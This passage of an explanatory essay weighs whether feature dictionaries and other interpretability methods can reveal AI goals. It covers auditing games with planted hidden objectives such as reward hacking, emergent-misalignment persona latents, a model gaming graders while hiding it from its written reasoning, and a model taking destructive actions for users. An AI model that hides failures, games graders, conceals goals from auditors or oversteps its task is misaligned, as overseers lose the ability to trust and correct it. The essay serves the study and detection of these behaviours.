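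The diamond maximizer has the same difficulty, because its goal depends on which atoms are bonded to which. A realistic AI would also switch between levels of description, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, there was no known proposal for reasoning about probabilities across such levels, even with unlimited computing power. One critic of Wentworth's approach adds that people must identify an AI's concepts and also learn how it combines them into possible states of the world before they can define a goal over those states.

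Gao's reply in the 2024 exchange describes a relevant test. A researcher writes the best description they can for every latent and uses only the descriptions to predict how active each latent should be. They then reconstruct the activations from those predictions and run the rest of the model on them. If the descriptions capture what matters, the model should work almost as well as before. The test takes a lot of resources, and Gao predicted that basically all dictionaries of the time would do terribly.

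A more modest version of ARC's problem doesn't need all four premises. To reject a dangerous plan, the owner only has to learn that the camera won't show what is really happening, not how the trick works. A latent for tampering could reveal this in some cases even if nobody understood the rest of the dictionary. The owner could investigate whenever the latent was active, but couldn't conclude that the diamond was safe just because the latent was inactive.

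## Whether features reveal the goals of capable systems

If a "tampering" latent became active in the vault's AI, the owner would still have to find out why. The AI might be planning to fool the camera, predicting what a burglar would do, or reading a manual on camera security. The latent could accurately indicate that the AI is representing tampering in all three cases, but it would reveal the AI's own aim only in the first.

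### Three readings of a "deception" latent

Suppose a language model works as a coding assistant, and people have labelled one of its latents "deception". The latent could be active for any of these reasons:

- **The model represents the concept.** It is reading an encyclopedia article about deception, and nobody is deceiving anyone.
- **The model represents someone else's goal.** It is summarising emails in which a supplier hides a defect from a customer.
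- **The goal guides the model's own choices.** It has failed to fix a bug and is writing a report that hides the failure from the user.

Rewriting the text can help distinguish a latent for the concept from one for someone else's goal. In a new version of the emails, the supplier could make the same false statement by mistake. A latent that tracks the intention to deceive should then be inactive, while a latent for the general topic may stay active.

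To find out whether deception guides the model's own choices, researchers have to intervene while it is choosing. They could remove the latent's contribution as the model writes its report and see whether the report becomes honest. They would also need to remove other, equally active latents for comparison, to see whether the change is specific to this one.

Strengthening the latent is a weaker test, because a strong enough push along a "deception" direction may make a model lie when it otherwise never would, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment suggests.

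Even the removal test doesn't identify the goal, because deception is usually a means to something else. The assistant's goal may be to get a high rating or to avoid further training. If the goal is a high rating, the assistant should stop hiding failures when honesty is rated higher, and start flattering users when flattery is. A claim about a goal therefore has to predict behaviour in new situations.

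Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, and could use such latents to steer the model. But these were selected examples, and they did not measure how often a "deception" latent is active when a model deceives and when it doesn't. Anyone using the latent to detect deception would need to know both rates before relying on it.

### Searching for a planted objective

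To measure such rates, researchers need models whose goals they know, so they usually plant the goals themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective (seeking high scores in training rather than what the scores were meant to measure) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

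Three of the four teams uncovered the model's hidden objective, which is good evidence that people can sometimes do this. It is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, because auditors also had tools that need no access to a model's internals. One of these tools makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. A result from four teams can't show how much an autoencoder adds to such tools or to reading the training data, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

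Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the versions on chats that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to disclose it.

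The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| user messages for the model to write, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
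| forced openings for the model's replies, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| none, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help in individual cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when someone discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, trained on documents, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. (Forced openings with a helper model did better still, at 15 of 16.)

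In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the autoencoder. The hidden behaviour was to pass coding tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same latents. The set-up may also have put autoencoders at a disadvantage, because the tool reported only latents that were active on 50 generic prompts. Latents for a goal that matters only in certain situations might not be active on any of those prompts.

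### Planted goals may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about real misalignment. Narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that develops over a long training process could be spread more widely. Success in their experiments also depended on the training method. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest method and 22.2% for the hardest.

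*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in medical models with planted gender or race biases. An auditing agent could use black-box tools, an autoencoder or the Jacobian lens. The lens tended to reveal less about the bias in gender-biased models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). In race-biased models, it tended to reveal more when the model was more accurate on the clinical task (a correlation of 0.49). A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the bias was planted.

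One reply is that tests with planted goals overstate how well black-box methods work. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) points out that AI companies put far more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers do with test models. A commercial model's output may therefore reveal less about its goals than its internals do.

*AuditBench* allows a rough check of this argument. It used two methods to prevent models from confessing, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. If the commenter is right, tools that read internals should hold up well on models trained with that method, but agents with such tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone. The black-box tools also lost most of their advantage when the model had learned its behaviour from chats. On the hardest models, no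 tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is closer to a goal that nobody planted. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

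Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated the cause at OpenAI. They first showed that bad advice has the same effect. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. They then compared the model before and after such training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, using text from its original training data.
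2. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 promising latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten directions, which reduced the misalignment.

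The latent with the strongest effect is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts for a model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

This is much better evidence than a list of safety-related latents, because steering worked in both directions. Steering misaligned models away from the latent made them behave better, so it probably influences their behaviour. But the same latent is also active when a model reads a villain's lines, so it can represent someone else's character or shape the model's own behaviour, depending on the context. A monitor that ignored the context would raise false alarms on crime novels. Wang and colleagues largely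 avoided this problem by comparing two models on the same prompts.

The toxic persona latent also became more active before tests detected misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, clear misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The latent's activation rose substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although other tests found increased deception.

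Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that elicited it, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training. To see how much this knowledge mattered, they repeated the ranking using only the training examples. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone would still have had to recognise these latents as important, and the researchers don't know how well the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

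Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Steering a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that models learn such characters from ordinary human writing.

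There is some doubt about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly switch a model between misaligned and aligned behavior. The paper reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. This is a good reason to distrust a latent that separates two sets of models trained on different data. The steering results are harder to explain by differences in the training data, since the researchers changed the model's activations directly.

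A persona is also not quite a goal. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did increase them. This looks more like the model imitating different characters than pursuing one aim by any available means. A persona may still matter more than a goal in current models if their misbehaviour comes mostly from the character they adopt.

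### Superposition, or just a direction?

The persona studies used dictionaries with far more latents than dimensions, which makes sense if models represent more features than they have dimensions. But their main result, that a certain direction controls misalignment, would still hold if the model had a separate dimension for every feature.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure without a sparse autoencoder. Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

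For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared directions from the model's activations while it was trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

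So the dictionary was convenient for finding the persona but not necessary. Wang and colleagues say that autoencoders let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. That helps when nobody knows what to look for, which fits Peng and colleagues' view that autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts. Nadaf already knew from the earlier work that personas were worth testing.

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also explain emergent misalignment with directions alone, without requiring a shortage of dimensions. Training could in principle teach a model to give bad advice on one subject and change nothing else, and they found a direction for this narrow solution. But the direction for general misalignment achieves a lower loss and is more robust to disturbances, so ordinary training leads to it instead.

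Minegishi and colleagues (2026) rely on the theory more directly by using the overlap between feature directions to predict which training data will cause misbehaviour. Interference suggests how overlap could have this effect. If the direction for villainous characters overlaps with the one for bad medical advice, training a model to give such advice also increases activation along the villain direction, even if that doesn't help the model give the advice.

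In the persona explanation, by contrast, training strengthens the villain feature because the feature itself helps produce bad advice. If the feature rose only through interference, a model without it should still be able to learn the bad advice. In Nadaf's experiment, however, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This favours the persona explanation only weakly, because directions that contrast reckless with careful speakers probably include much of what a model needs to give reckless advice.

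Overlap between two features also doesn't prove that the model lacks room for them. Wang and colleagues found that their ten latents had directions significantly more similar to each other than those of random latents. Villains and bad advice are related ideas, so their directions might be similar even in a model with dimensions to spare. Prieto and colleagues' definition would count this as superposition if a decoder could recover both features, but the original explanation, that there are too many features for the available dimensions, would need separate evidence.

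### Feature-reading before a model's release

By 2026, developers were using features in their own safety assessments. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to identify the latents that mattered to the model's behavior. A gradient estimates how much a small change in a latent would alter the output, so this method gives better evidence of what guides the model's choices than a list of the most active latents. Researchers still need to remove or change the latent to confirm the estimate.

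Anthropic has also tried reading activations without a dictionary. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it used one trained model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) reports that the related model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and uses interpretability to analyse these actions. In such cases, it matters whose goal a latent represents, because a model that deletes files to finish a user's task faster may have no harmful aim of its own. A search for malice in its activations could easily miss the danger.

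According to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026), the same card also reports on coding exercises where models had a high risk of gaming the grader. About 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model exploited it. The model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning, so only interpretability tools revealed it. This affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

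This may be the most useful result of its kind so far, because anyone who monitored only the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly all of it. But awareness of a grader is a belief about the situation, not a goal. That awareness makes other tests less trustworthy, because the model may behave better when it expects a grade. Detecting it doesn't show what the model would do when it doesn't expect one.

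Looking for a model's goals in its internals doesn't always require a dictionary of features. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges methods by how well they work on concrete safety problems.

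### When no warning latent is active

The discussion so far covers latents that someone found, but declaring a model safe would also require drawing a conclusion from not finding any. In his essay on deceptive AI, Nanda argues that interpretability falls short here. He once believed it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that neither interpretability nor black-box testing will give high reliability against superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He names superposition and the errors of current tools among the obstacles.

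How much a negative result is worth depends on the detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and that an audit never gives false alarms:

| Share of harmful goals the audit would detect | Chance of a harmful goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A clean result is very reassuring if the audit is strong but almost worthless if it is weak. Nobody knows how strong an audit is at finding goals that models learn by themselves. Testing it on planted goals can provide an estimate, but the estimate will be too high if planted goals are easier to find than learned ones.

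One participant in the discussion suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Nanda replies that a reconstruction can carry more information than people think, for example in the exact strengths of the latents, or because a latent doesn't quite mean what its label implies. He also worries about what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense. Another participant doubts that any explanation so far has covered more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have studied.

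Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. An imperfect detector is useful if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards, and it may help most with systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent. The evidence fits this modest role fairly well, since the toxic persona latent's activation rose before behavioural tests gave a positive result.

### Retargeting the search

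John Wentworth has proposed a much more ambitious use of interpretability. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggests changing an AI's goal directly. The plan, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
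3. Connect that process to the chosen concept, so that the AI searches for ways to achieve it.

The plan assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, which is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that it has a general search process that can accept different goals, as a route planner accepts different destinations. If both assumptions hold, the method would eliminate what Wentworth calls the inner alignment problem, because people would set the AI's goal themselves instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

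Feature dictionaries could help with the first step, although Wentworth expects people to have to write the target in the AI's own concepts rather than find it already represented. They are less suited to the second, because a search process is a computation that runs over many stages and need not have a direction of its own. Methods that decompose a network's weights into mechanisms seem better suited, but so far they have mostly worked on toy networks.

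More importantly, such a process may not exist. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one critic thinks this assumption is unlikely to be true because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He also argues that pure search is too inefficient. A model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of the work is deciding which few to consider, and the old goal may already be built into those decisions.

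Another critic uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. It searches, but it relies on rules of thumb that estimate whether a move helps to win, and on tables of solved endgames. To make it maximise its number of pawns instead, someone would have to replace those rules and tables, because changing only the stated goal would leave them aimed at winning. The goal of winning is spread over the whole program, so researchers could not read it fully from a single latent or remove it with a single edit.

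Wentworth replies that a system can generate rules of thumb for new goals as it needs them. To find a path through a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, and the same method works for any destination. He also points to people, who take on very different tasks at work and figure out how to do them. A mind like this may run its search process many times on smaller problems, and only the outermost goal would need to change. The first critic accepts that a trained system could have this structure but expects real ones to be more specialised.

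The persona experiments give this plan only limited support. They show that a few directions can broadly influence a model's behavior, which makes it more plausible that something important about a model's aims is easy to locate. But the researchers changed which character the model resembled, and nobody has shown that these directions supply the goal for a search. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights after training, and all three failed. In the clearest case, the model regenerated most of the relevant activity in the directions the edit had cleared.

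Wentworth suggests that if AI systems have no retargetable search, they may be less dangerous. That is true only if dangerous capability requires retargetable search. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, and its goal is built into specialised parts. An AI with similarly specialised skills for persuading people or breaking into computers could do great harm, and auditors would have no single place to look for its goal.
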